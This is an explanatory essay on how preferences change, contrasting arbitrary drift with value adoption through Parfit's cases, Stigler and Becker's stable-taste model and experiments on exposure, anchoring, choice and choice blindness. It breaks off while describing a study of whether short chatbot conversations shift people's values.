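# Preference change: arbitrary drift and the adoption of new values

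## What changes when a preference changes

Research on preference change in moral philosophy, decision theory and economics concerns how people come to want things they did not want before, and what they should do when the new wants conflict with the old ones. Rational choice theorists have mostly taken a person's preferences as fixed and asked what it would be sensible to do given those preferences. But people's preferences do change, and not always in the same way.

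Joan and Colin both used to eat meat and no longer do. Joan lost her taste for it. Over a few years, steak came to seem heavy and slightly unpleasant, and she ordered it less and less until she stopped. If a friend asks why, she can only say that she would rather have something else. Colin may still like the smell of bacon, but he came to think that animals matter. He read about how pigs live, argued about it with his brother, and concluded that his dinner was not worth the harm to the pig.

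Joan and Colin have both stopped eating meat and now buy the same food, but back when they ate meat, each paid in advance for half a cow, and the butcher is now calling to arrange delivery. Joan doesn't want the beef because she no longer enjoys meat. If the taste came back before delivery day, she would eat it happily, and nothing would have gone wrong. Colin thinks his old preference was a mistake, which the philosopher Derek Parfit would have called a change of mind. If he woke up craving steak, he would treat the craving as a temptation. A friend answering the butcher for them would need to know what Joan currently enjoys and how Colin thinks he ought to live. Philosophers disagree about how much more weight Colin's judgment should get than Joan's taste, and about whether it should outweigh what he wanted for thirty years, but these questions are hard even to ask without knowing which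 kind of change took place.

### Preferences, values and some ways they shift

A preference is a mental state of wanting one thing more than another. It guides choice, so someone who wants tea more than coffee will usually order tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that a preference always compares two things, whereas "good" or "desired" can apply to one thing alone. Some economists have used the word only for the pattern in a person's choices, not for any mental state behind it. In that sense, Joan and Colin have the same preference because they order the same dishes, and there is nothing further to ask about what changed in each of them.

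A value is something a person not only wants but also thinks is worth wanting and treats as a source of reasons. Someone who values honesty hands back the extra ten pounds a cashier gave her by mistake, though she would like to keep the money.

Psychologists have looked for the difference in people like Joan and Colin. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) called the process that turns a preference into a value "moralization". In 1987 they collected questionnaires from about a hundred people who avoided meat, and compared 36 whose first reasons had been moral or ecological with 26 whose first reasons had concerned health. The moral group rejected a wider range of animal foods (23.8 against 19.9 on a scale from 9 to 27), gave more reasons and found meat more disgusting. Yet the two groups hardly differed in how much they liked the sensory qualities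 of meat, which the psychologists had not predicted. The evidence is modest, since the volunteers came from around one university and had to recall their first reasons. In *On the moralization of vegetarianism and differences between health and moral vegetarians*, Feldman and co-authors have since proposed to repeat the study.

Joan's route seems to be the rarer one among vegetarians. In an earlier survey that Rozin and colleagues cite, only 12% gave dislike or repulsion as a cause of giving up meat, and revulsion more often came afterwards. After ten years Colin may find meat as unpleasant as Joan does, so his present feelings about it are a poor guide to why he gave it up.

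Some apparent changes in preference are noise, meaning that a person's answers vary while the underlying preference stays the same. A diner who likes soup and salad about equally may order soup one day and salad the next. Similarly, people did not always give the same answer when researchers repeatedly asked them which patient should get a donated kidney.

Drift is a lasting change in a fundamental preference when the person sees no reason that supports the change. A fundamental preference is, roughly, one that does not rest on any other preference. Joan's preference drifted, and so did the preference of the man who took two sugars in his tea at twenty and takes none at forty, though he never decided to cut down.

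Value adoption is coming to see something as worth wanting, in response to reasons or to experience of it. Colin responded mainly to reasons. A woman responds to experience when she goes to string quartet concerts to keep her husband company and after a season or two begins to hear what is good in the music.

Drift and value adoption do not cover every change of preference. A man who gives up meat because his doctor warns him about his heart still wants to stay healthy, as he did before, but has learned something about how. Moral values can also turn back into mere preferences, a process Rozin and colleagues illustrate with American attitudes to divorce. Corruption is a change for the worse in what a person judges worth wanting. An official who has accepted small gifts for years may come to believe, sincerely, that looking after one's friends is only fair. This is not drift, because he sees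 a reason for his new outlook, but he came to it through the gifts rather than the merits of the case. A single change can also pass from one kind to another, as it would if Joan, having already stopped eating meat, read Colin's books and agreed with them.

When an earlier and a later preference conflict, the one that takes precedence in deciding what to do overrides the other. A woman gives a friend her car keys at the start of a party and asks for them back at midnight, after several drinks. If the friend keeps the keys, the earlier preference overrides the later one.

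The same problem arises in value learning, which means inferring what people want or value from their choices and statements so that an AI system can act on it. For example, software might order a household's groceries based on past orders. If the family buys no meat for a month, the designers need a way to tell whether that was noise, a lasting shift in taste or a conviction, because each calls for a different order next month.

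### Derived and fundamental change

The word "fundamental" in the definition of drift needs explaining. In *Preference Change*, their 2023 introduction to the subject, Strohmaier and Messerli approach it through a choice between two lottery tickets. Someone holds out a ticket in each hand and offers a woman her pick. She doesn't care which she gets until she learns that the left ticket is the winner, and then she strongly prefers that one.

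In decision theory, a ticket's value to her is the value of the prize multiplied by her estimate of the chance of winning it. If each ticket has one chance in 100,000 of winning a million dollars, and every dollar matters to her equally, then each ticket is worth ten dollars to her. Once she is certain that the left ticket will win, it is worth a million dollars to her and the other is worth nothing. She now strongly prefers the left ticket, though she likes money exactly as much as she did before.

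A preference change is derived when it follows from new information while the person's fundamental preferences stay the same. A preference is fundamental if none of the person's other preferences, taken together with her beliefs, underlies or justifies it. For example, someone might want the left of two lottery tickets because she believes it will win, and want to win because she would like to be rich. Eventually she has no further reason to give and simply likes one thing more than another. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that the reasons have to end, because a finite mind cannot store an endless chain of preferences, and a chain that looped back on itself would look like circular reasoning.

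People differ in which preferences they hold for their own sake. Two believers might always appear to act alike, even though one wants above all to do good and obeys God because she thinks God commands the good, while the other wants above all to obey God and does good because God commands it.

Fundamental preference change is a change in one of these bottom-level preferences. Information can bring one about, so a change that begins with someone learning something is not always derived. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who has always enjoyed social events and receives a letter with the news that someone she loved has died. The news is traumatic, and she loses her liking for company. This change is not derived, because no deeper preference of hers, combined with the news, yields a preference for staying at home.

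She might instead learn from a different letter that the friends who host the parties laugh at her behind her back. She has always wanted to be among people who like her, and she now knows that she won't find them there. If she no longer wants to go, that change is derived, because the letter's contents support it. The news of the death caused a change without supporting it. So drift can have a clear cause, but it lacks a reason that the person herself would give for wanting the new thing.

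This complicates Colin's story. Rozin and colleagues mention watching animals being slaughtered among the experiences that can turn meat-eating into a moral matter. A visit to a slaughterhouse might give a man evidence about what animals go through. It might also affect him as the news of the death affected the grieving woman, making him sick at the sight of meat without informing him of anything. He could well both learn something and become nauseated, and then mistake the nausea for an insight.

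### The case for stable tastes

All of this assumes that fundamental preferences change. The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought that behaviour could be explained without this assumption. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everybody, like the Rocky Mountains. In their view, an economist who explains new behaviour by a new taste has given up too early and should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

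Stigler and Becker's method depends on separating the goods people buy from the "commodities" they really want. Households produce commodities by combining purchased goods with their own time and skill. Shops don't sell commodities, but each commodity has a "shadow price", the cost to the household of producing one more unit. In their account, tastes for commodities stay the same while shadow prices change.

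Music is their example of a benign addiction. The more good music some people hear, the more of it they want, which looks like a growing taste. On the stable-taste account, a listener produces "music appreciation" out of hours of listening and a trained ear, and past listening trains the ear. One more unit of appreciation then costs

w/MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour yields, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later. As the ear improves, MP rises and the cost tends to fall, at least while the listener is young. The listener consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more of most things when they get cheaper.

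With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from later doses. The sign in front of A therefore becomes a plus, and the cost of euphoria rises over time. Suppose a dose once produced one unit of euphoria and now produces half a unit. A user whose demand barely responds to cost might go from ten units to nine, which now take eighteen doses. His heroin use has nearly doubled and his euphoria has fallen, even though he wants euphoria as much as he did before.

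On a similar account, people want fashionable clothes for social distinction. A jacket that set its wearer apart one year does little to distinguish her once everyone has it, so she buys a different jacket for the same purpose. Distinction is also scarce, so when some people take up a new look, others have to spend more to keep their social standing.

One strength of the proposal is that it makes predictions, for instance that a tax will reduce an addict's use of a harmful drug only slightly, whereas anyone can invent a change of taste after the fact to fit whatever happened. Stigler and Becker dismissed such appeals as "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures", which they sometimes are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change because of the paper.

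But Strohmaier and Messerli reply that contradictory models can fit the same behaviour, so a model that fits need not be true, and choosing between them requires other grounds. For heroin, the drug's effect on the brain provides such grounds. If preferences are mental states that the brain realises, it would be surprising if heavy use left all the fundamental ones unchanged. Growing up and pregnancy plausibly affect fundamental preferences too. The stable-taste model is also not always simpler, since "euphoria capital" and an inelastic demand for euphoria are extra assumptions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that self-restraint is hard to make sense of unless the things that motivate a person can really change.

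Colin could be redescribed in the same way, as someone who always wanted to avoid causing needless suffering and only later found out that eating meat caused it. That may be true of some vegetarians. But if Colin knew the facts for years and shrugged them off, we would have to credit him with a concern that nothing he said or did ever showed, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that description.

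When an earlier preference and a later one serve the same ends, the better-informed one should usually override the other. This rule doesn't help when tastes change fundamentally, because Joan at fifty knows no more than Joan at thirty about whether steak is nice. Three separate questions then need answers. How does each kind of change come about? How can anyone, including the person who has changed, tell one kind from another? And when an earlier preference conflicts with a later one, which should override the other?

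## Changing one's mind and ceasing to care

Nobody would accuse Joan of betraying her younger self if she told the butcher to keep her half of the cow. She wanted the beef because she expected to enjoy it, and now she wouldn't. Some past desires are harder to set aside. A man may have wanted something for decades, and wanted it to happen even if he stopped caring about it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether such a man still has any reason to bring it about after he has stopped caring. The answer depends largely on whether he decided that the thing was not worth wanting or simply became interested in other things.

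Parfit raised the question to challenge the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would make his own life go best. People who hold this theory usually think that timing makes no difference, so that next year's toothache matters as much as today's. Parfit thought this combination of views was unstable. As Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021), if someone may ask why he should make sacrifices for other people, he may equally ask why he should do so now for the person he will be in twenty years.

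Lost desires pose a problem for anyone who thinks that the timing of a desire is irrelevant. If a person's life goes well when his desires are fulfilled, and it doesn't matter when he has them, then the desires he has lost should count too. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain avoids this problem, because nobody can improve a past experience, whereas a man can still fulfill a desire that he had at twenty and has since lost.

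### Desires that lapse and desires that don't

Someone who wants to swim when the moon comes up may want to swim only if she still feels like it then. Parfit described such a desire as conditional on its own persistence. If she loses the desire, she can ignore it, because its condition has failed. Many desires for enjoyment are conditional in this way, presumably including Joan's old taste for steak.

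Other desires have no such condition. A woman on a train tells a fellow passenger about her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that the feeling won't last. Still, he wants her to succeed even if that happens after he has stopped wanting it.

The clearest cases are desires about what happens after one's death. A grandmother who expects no afterlife may want her family to keep the farm after she dies. She can't mean "provided I still want it then". Some philosophers think that selling the farm would go against her interests even though she will never know. Parfit left the dead out of his argument because they have no decisions to make. He looked instead for a living person who had lost an unconditional desire.

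He imagined a man who works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a preservation fund. The man's two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of the people who saved it. He wants both even if he later stops caring about them. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring what happens to the city. Should he keep paying into the fund?

The money would help him with what he wants now. But if timing makes no difference, and a strong desire counts for more the longer someone has it, his two old desires may outweigh the new one. Suppose he has five years to live and wants the new thing as strongly as he wanted each of the old ones. Each old desire lasted fifty years, ten times as long as the new one will. A Self-interest Theorist who reasons like this has to call it irrational for the man to cancel his payments, although he no longer wants to continue them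 and never will again.

Few people would accept that conclusion, but some accept an idea behind it. According to the talk *Past Desires and Well-being*, H. E. Baber holds that fulfilling a person's past unconditional desires contributes to her well-being. The speaker set out to show that anyone who explains well-being by the fulfilment of desires has to reject Baber's view.

### Changing one's mind

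A defender of the Self-interest Theory might reply that the man must have changed his mind about Venice, and that people may ignore the desires they lose by changing their minds. Every change of desire is a change of mind in a loose sense, but Parfit meant a change in one's view about what is worth desiring. Colin changed his mind in this sense.

Parfit found the reply plausible as far as it goes. Suppose a woman has saved for years to visit a shrine because she believed a saint healed people there, and then she loses her faith. Her desire to go depended on that belief, so if she still counted the desire in favour of going, she would be giving weight to something she no longer thinks is a reason.

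Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers another explanation on behalf of people who think there are facts about what is valuable. On their view, a person's values are her best estimates of those facts, and her present estimates already take her earlier ones into account. Counting the earlier ones again would be like averaging today's weather forecast with yesterday's. Pettigrew himself does not assume that there are such facts, and argues that past values can sometimes deserve weight, for instance when a person benefits from sacrifices her younger self made.

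The permission to ignore a rejected ideal is limited, because Parfit was asking here what it is rational for someone to do given his beliefs, which can differ from what he has most reason to do. A man who drinks poisoned wine isn't being irrational if he has no sign that it is poisoned, even though he has most reason not to drink it. Similarly, someone may rationally ignore an ideal he has rejected even if he was wrong to reject it.

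### The man who wanted to be a poet

From the age of seven until he was 24, Parfit wanted most to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. When he was older, he no longer had this desire. He had changed his mind only in the sense that his plans were different, and he still thought poetry was as worthwhile as ever.

So he couldn't set the old desire aside, as the woman with the shrine could, by pointing to a belief he had given up. His preference drifted, whereas Colin came to hold a new value. Parfit explained such drift by the limits of human attention. Far more things are worth caring about than anyone can care about strongly, so a person's concern can pass from one to another without the person deciding that the new one matters more. For example, the passenger who forgets the woman on the train has not concluded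 that her success is unimportant.

Parfit thought most people would find it hard to believe that the former poet has a reason to write poems now, and he used their reaction to put a dilemma to the Self-interest Theorist. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, the man has a strong reason to write poems even though he has no desire to. If the theorist denies this, he admits that a desire can lose its weight because it is in the past. He then needs a new explanation of why a future desire should weigh as much as a present one, since the person doesn't have the future desire now either.

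This is a good argument against the Self-interest Theory, but it doesn't explain why the old desire to write should count for nothing. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper takes Parfit to hold that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and has doubts about Parfit's case for this.

Followers of David Hume, who traced reasons for action to desires, can explain why a person who loses a desire also loses the reason it gave him. According to *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001), a value can justify actions only while the person holds it. But this explanation applies equally to Colin and the poet, so whether someone changed his judgement or merely stopped caring would make no difference to what he should do about the old desire.

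According to Chappell, Parfit later argued that reasons come from what makes things worth wanting, not from the wanting itself. On that view, the former poet may have some reason to write poems, because poetry is worth writing, but what he wanted at fifteen gives him no additional reason. The man who worked for Venice is a harder case, because Chappell counts success in one's central life goals among the things that may be good in themselves, and fifty years of work on Venice looks like one.

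### The young man who foresees respectability

People can sometimes see a change of mind coming. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel described someone who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He might judge those future values worthless and refuse to provide for them. Or he might treat both sets of values like tastes, on the principle that people should live in whatever style they choose, and take care that he can still become respectable later.

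A Self-interest Theorist has to recommend the second course. The young man shouldn't sign a petition that might embarrass him in middle age, unless signing is better when he weighs his whole life impartially. He can allow for the chance that his prediction is wrong, but he can't discount his future values merely because he finds them contemptible.

Parfit thought that weighing them equally would be clearly irrational and perhaps impossible. To treat something as a value, and not just a taste, is to think that it can be more or less justified than its rivals. If the young man gives status the same weight as spontaneity while believing that status is worthless, he is treating status as a reason when he thinks it isn't one. Parfit compared this with belief. A person can't sincerely say that the earth is round but that he doesn't believe it, though he can say that it is round and that he once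 didn't believe it, or may one day stop believing it. People have to treat what they now believe as true, but not what they used to believe or will believe.

Nagel observed that a young man who refuses to provide for his future values is appealing to timeless reasons, since he takes his present values to be valid in later years too. Parfit agreed that the man is trying to act on values that hold at all times. But the man can only act on the values he now thinks hold, and in that sense his reasons still depend on when he is deciding.

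The argument permits less than it may seem to. The young man can think that status is worthless and still not want his older self to be miserable. Lying awake at forty-five worrying about money is bad by his present standards too, so he has a reason to save something. The argument also works only against values that he rejects. If he merely expects to care about different good things, such as peace and quiet in middle age, his relation to his future is like the poet's relation to his past. Brink (2003), in *Prudence and Authenticity*, describes the tension that remains. Prudence seems to require such a person to moderate his current ideals for the sake of later ones, which can look inauthentic. The forecast also depends partly on what he does now, since he may never come to regret signing petitions if he keeps doing it.

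### Growing wiser and growing worse

Nagel's young man expects his values to get worse, but someone who expects to grow wiser should apparently give her future values more weight than her present ones. This looks like a counterexample to Parfit's view. Parfit replied that once she can predict a particular change in her values, she has in effect already made it.

A junior doctor may think patients should always get every treatment that might prolong their lives. She notices the older colleagues she most respects have come to think otherwise, and she expects to agree with them in ten years, because by then she will have seen what they have. If she really believes her later view will be better justified than her present one, she already holds the later view. Philosophers call formal versions of this idea reflection principles.

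The argument requires the doctor both to trust her future judgement and to predict what it will be. If she expects to grow wiser but has no idea how her opinions will change, she can hold them more loosely, but she doesn't know what to believe instead. If she predicts the change but thinks that exhaustion will cause it, the prediction gives her no reason to agree with her future opinion. Even when she has both the trust and the prediction, only her judgement changes ahead of time, not her feelings. For example, a man may accept on good authority that string quartets are worth loving and still find them dull.

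Parfit reasoned in the same way about people who expect their judgement to decline. He mentioned poets who make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Someone who regards his own change of mind as a corruption can't dismiss the old desire by saying that he has since thought better of it, and he should give more weight to what he used to value.

It is hard to see how someone could apply this exception to himself. If he thinks his old ideals were better, his judgement has not really changed. Parfit accepted this, and said that such a person would still have his old beliefs, even if he cared less. But the official who came to believe in favours for friends sees nothing to correct. His old scruples can influence him only if he has kept some of them, or if something makes him distrust the way he lost them. Other people may recognise the corruption, and the person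 himself may foresee it. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman fears that his socialist ideals will fade.

### How sharp is the line?

All of this assumes that we can tell whether someone has changed his judgement or only stopped caring. Sometimes we can. A man who has lost interest in writing poems may be delighted if his daughter starts, whereas Colin won't be delighted if his daughter starts eating veal. But the man who gave up on Venice may have done either, since we know only that a new passion took over. Readers also confuse the two without noticing. Pettigrew mentions Parfit's poet in passing as someone who changed his mind, which is true only in the sense that his plans changed.

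Parfit thought that changing one's mind would still differ from ceasing to care even if, as some philosophers hold, wanting something always involves evaluating it. A man who can want to write poems only because he sees some good in poetry can stop wanting to write them and still see that good as clearly as before.

The order of events causes more trouble. Suppose the man first gets bored with Venice, and then comes to agree with people who say that the city is just a museum for tourists. He now rejects the judgement his old desire rested on, but that isn't why he lost the desire. Parfit gave his permission to people who lose a desire because they have changed their minds. But he justified it on the ground that the desire depended on a judgement the person now rejects, which is also true of the bored man. Extending the permission to him seems too generous, because anyone whose interest had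 drifted could then excuse himself by thinking a little less of what he left behind.

A person can seem to have changed his mind when his values are still the same. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants a priest. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who attributed this kind of example to Parfit and James Griffin, suggested that we might ignore the new desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew thinks Bill still values integrity more than comfort, but fear tempts him to act against his values, as a box of chocolates may tempt someone who still values her health. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God after standing day after day in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. Dying after a car accident on the way home, she also asks for a priest, but she does so because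 her values have changed.

### The arrogance of present certainty

Parfit worried that the young man might be arrogant in siding with the values he has now. If he has no reason to think he is more likely to be right today than at sixty, it may seem that he should give equal weight to the values he holds at each age.

Parfit thought that the doubt also applies between people. If the young man's present values have no special claim to be right, they have none compared with the values of his neighbours, some of whom are as thoughtful and well informed as he will ever be. By the same reasoning, their values should count equally with his. So the doubt doesn't support a theory on which each person gives weight to all of his own life and nobody else's. Parfit also saw force in the opposite view, that it is absurd to tell someone not to value more what he values more. He found the question puzzling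 and left it open, claiming only that neither argument helps the Self-interest Theorist.

Equal weight seems the wrong response to doubt for someone who has a decision to make. A juror who discovers that sensible people disagree with her should become less confident, but she needn't treat guilt and innocence as equally likely. If the young man adopted equal weights, he would be treating his values as tastes, and we could no longer distinguish Colin's change from Joan's. He can instead hold his values less firmly and be slower to do things he couldn't undo.

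Doubt about the present also gives him more reason to listen to his future self than to his past one. At sixty he will know things that he doesn't know now, while he still remembers most of what he knew at ten. The advice not to count an earlier estimate twice depends on his remembering what he knew earlier, and people sometimes forget. A landlord who was poor at twenty may have forgotten what it was like to choose between rent and food. If so, his opinion about rents at twenty is evidence he hasn't taken into account in his present one.

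## How preferences shift without a reason

Joan can't say why she stopped liking steak, but something must have caused it. Psychologists can change what people want, or at least what they say they want, without telling them anything new about the options. They have done this by showing people an object repeatedly, mentioning an irrelevant number, having people make a choice, or misleading them about what they chose. The shifts vary greatly in size and duration, and part of the best-known effect came from how psychologists measured it.

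### Familiarity

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, made-up Chinese characters and photographs of strangers, some of them once or twice and others as many as 25 times. People tended to think better of the ones they had seen more often. Seeing a made-up character 25 times is no evidence that it is good, so familiarity seems to have raised people's opinions without giving them a reason. Zajonc collected the ratings soon after the showings, so they don't show how long the liking lasted.

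Outside the laboratory, people who are exposed to something usually also learn about it. A woman who goes to string quartet concerts with her husband may have begun to hear what is good in the music, or she may have got used to the sound. She would look forward to the next concert either way, but if she has only got used to the sound, her taste has drifted.

### An arbitrary first price

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer could commit them to a real purchase. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in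 the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

To explain this, Ariely and colleagues suppose that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. A woman might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary bottle of wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, her range doesn't determine the answer, but she has to give one. If she says yes, she then has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers would be so consistent that an economist would conclude she has stable preferences, although they all depend on a first answer that could have been no.

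The students might just have been unsure what a keyboard was worth, so the researchers also tested unpleasant noises, which have no market price. After playing a sample, they asked some participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them had not closed after nine rounds. When the researchers ran auctions, bids within each group moved closer together, but towards a level that depended on whether the group had first been asked about 10 or 50 cents.

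The first number also had more influence than later ones. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested price. For half the students, the suggestions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the other half they fell from 90 to 10. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three figures, but the students who started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who started at 10.

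The number may not have changed how much the students minded the noise. In a version that used social security numbers, students afterwards ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Those with high numbers had demanded more money to listen, but they didn't rank the noise as more annoying. The number seems to have changed how they converted annoyance into dollars. The noise sessions lasted about 25 minutes, so we also don't know whether the students would have asked for the same amount a month later.

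The students may have had no earlier preference that the number could change. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after trying a sample of it. If so, an arbitrary cue can help create a preference where there was none, but drift requires a new preference to replace an old one.

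### Liking what one has chosen

People also seem to like things more once they have chosen them. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of household goods, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. People tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has picked a toaster over a coffee maker doesn't like to dwell on the coffee maker's good points, so she comes to think less of it. On this explanation, her preference can change without her learning anything new about either appliance.

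Psychologists relied on Brehm's design for half a century. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that it would give the same result if nobody's preferences changed at all. The usual measure is

spread = (C₂ − C₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are a person's ratings of the chosen item before and after the choice, and R₁ and R₂ are her ratings of the rejected item. Suppose a woman's true liking for two posters is 6.6 and 7.4 out of ten, and that it never changes. Her ratings wobble a little, and the first time she happens to give both posters a 7. When she has to choose, she will probably take the one she really likes better, say three times out of four. Her second ratings will on average match her true liking, so the spread will be 0.8 if she chose the better-liked poster and −0.8 if she chose the other. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 ×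 0.8, or 0.4. A psychologist would conclude that choosing had changed her preferences, when it had only revealed them.

Some researchers had compared the choosers with people who rated the items twice and never chose. But they usually left out any chooser who picked the item she had first rated lower, which about a quarter of people do. This removed people whose ratings were likely to move the other way, but only from one group. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with perfectly stable preferences and found that hard choices produced more spread than easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so finding it couldn't settle the question either.

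Chen and Risen tested their objection by asking some people to rate everything twice before choosing. Ratings of the items these people later chose had already risen relative to ratings of the items they rejected. Researchers can therefore subtract the spread when the choice comes last from the spread when it comes between the two ratings, and attribute the remainder to choosing. Chen and Risen found no remainder in their first study. When they made the choice more important to the participants, they found one that fell just short of statistical significance.

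Another solution is to make sure that the choice reveals nothing about existing preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. People afterwards gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to destinations that a computer had picked for them. This also answers the suggestion that choosers notice good points they had overlooked, since the letters contained no information about the destinations.

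Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the objection and estimated the effect of choosing on liking at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the older kind of study. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman have since pooled the studies that avoid the artefact and reached the conclusion in their title, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reported the effect even in infants too young to talk. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though a version of it can be saved. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* asked participants to compare the items directly and found no sign of the effect. On balance, choosing probably does raise liking, but by less than half as much as psychologists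 used to think.

It is unclear how long the extra liking lasts. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people still favoured the destinations they had chosen three years earlier, provided they had made the choice themselves. Izuma and Murayama were not convinced, for two reasons. To allow for Chen and Risen's artefact, the researchers had the same people choose again three years later, after giving their new ratings, and by then their choices may have been more or less erratic than the first time. The researchers also did not report a significant difference between the early and late choices in the three-year results. The effect may also be confined to things people don't feel strongly about. Kanwal and Tran (2026) survey research on preference change in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that choices change preferences most often when those preferences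 were weak or uncertain to begin with.

### Defending an answer one never gave

People can also be mistaken about what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University let people choose between two photographs, jams or teas, then secretly gave them the one they had turned down. Many people didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the item they were given. The psychologists called this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that some studies have found people like the item they had rejected more a few seconds after the switch. Chen and Risen's artefact can't explain this, because these people had originally chosen the other item.

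Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick with moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

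The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had firmly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have firmly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter restated each position before the participant defended it.

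Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, usually because they assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of them accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then read what people had said in defence of their views, and agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. These people had started with definite opinions, since the average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did not catch more of the reversals.

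Hall and colleagues argue that if accepting a reversal meant a person never had a real opinion, half the Swedish population would have no real opinions about the most prominent moral issues of the day. The rating scale might have failed to capture what people thought, but then most opinion surveys would have the same problem, and the participants often defended their reversed answers convincingly.

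The participants may have kept their opinions but been wrong about what they had said, and made the best case they could for the answers they thought they had given. The survey can't rule this out, because the experimenters revealed the trick at the end and did not ask the participants for their opinions again.

In the first of two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly altered some of the answers. When participants rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was larger among those who had also given arguments for the altered answers. In his thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg likewise singles out confabulation, in which people sincerely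 give explanations they have made up without realising it.

A week is long enough to suggest that at least some people really changed their minds. But such a change is not drift, because by the end the person sees reasons for his new view, some of which may be good. Yet he looked for them only because somebody had tampered with his form, and he could probably have found equally good reasons for the opposite view. Whether he has adopted a value depends on whether having reasons for a view is enough, or whether those reasons must also explain how he came to hold it.

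### Ten minutes with a language model

The experimenters in the clipboard survey set out to reverse particular opinions. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) examined whether a conversation could shift people's values when nobody was trying to. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas from people seeking advice, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Participants wrote advice on each one and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

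For the second dilemma, 150 of the participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

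The questionnaire described people who cared about various things, and participants rated how similar they were to each person from 1 to 6. The researchers first subtracted each participant's average rating, so that someone who gave high ratings to everything wouldn't seem to care about everything more than other people do. They then calculated

personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE)/7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST)/10

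where OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (wanting success and power), CO is conservation (wanting security and tradition) and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). The numbers are weights that match the number of questions about each.

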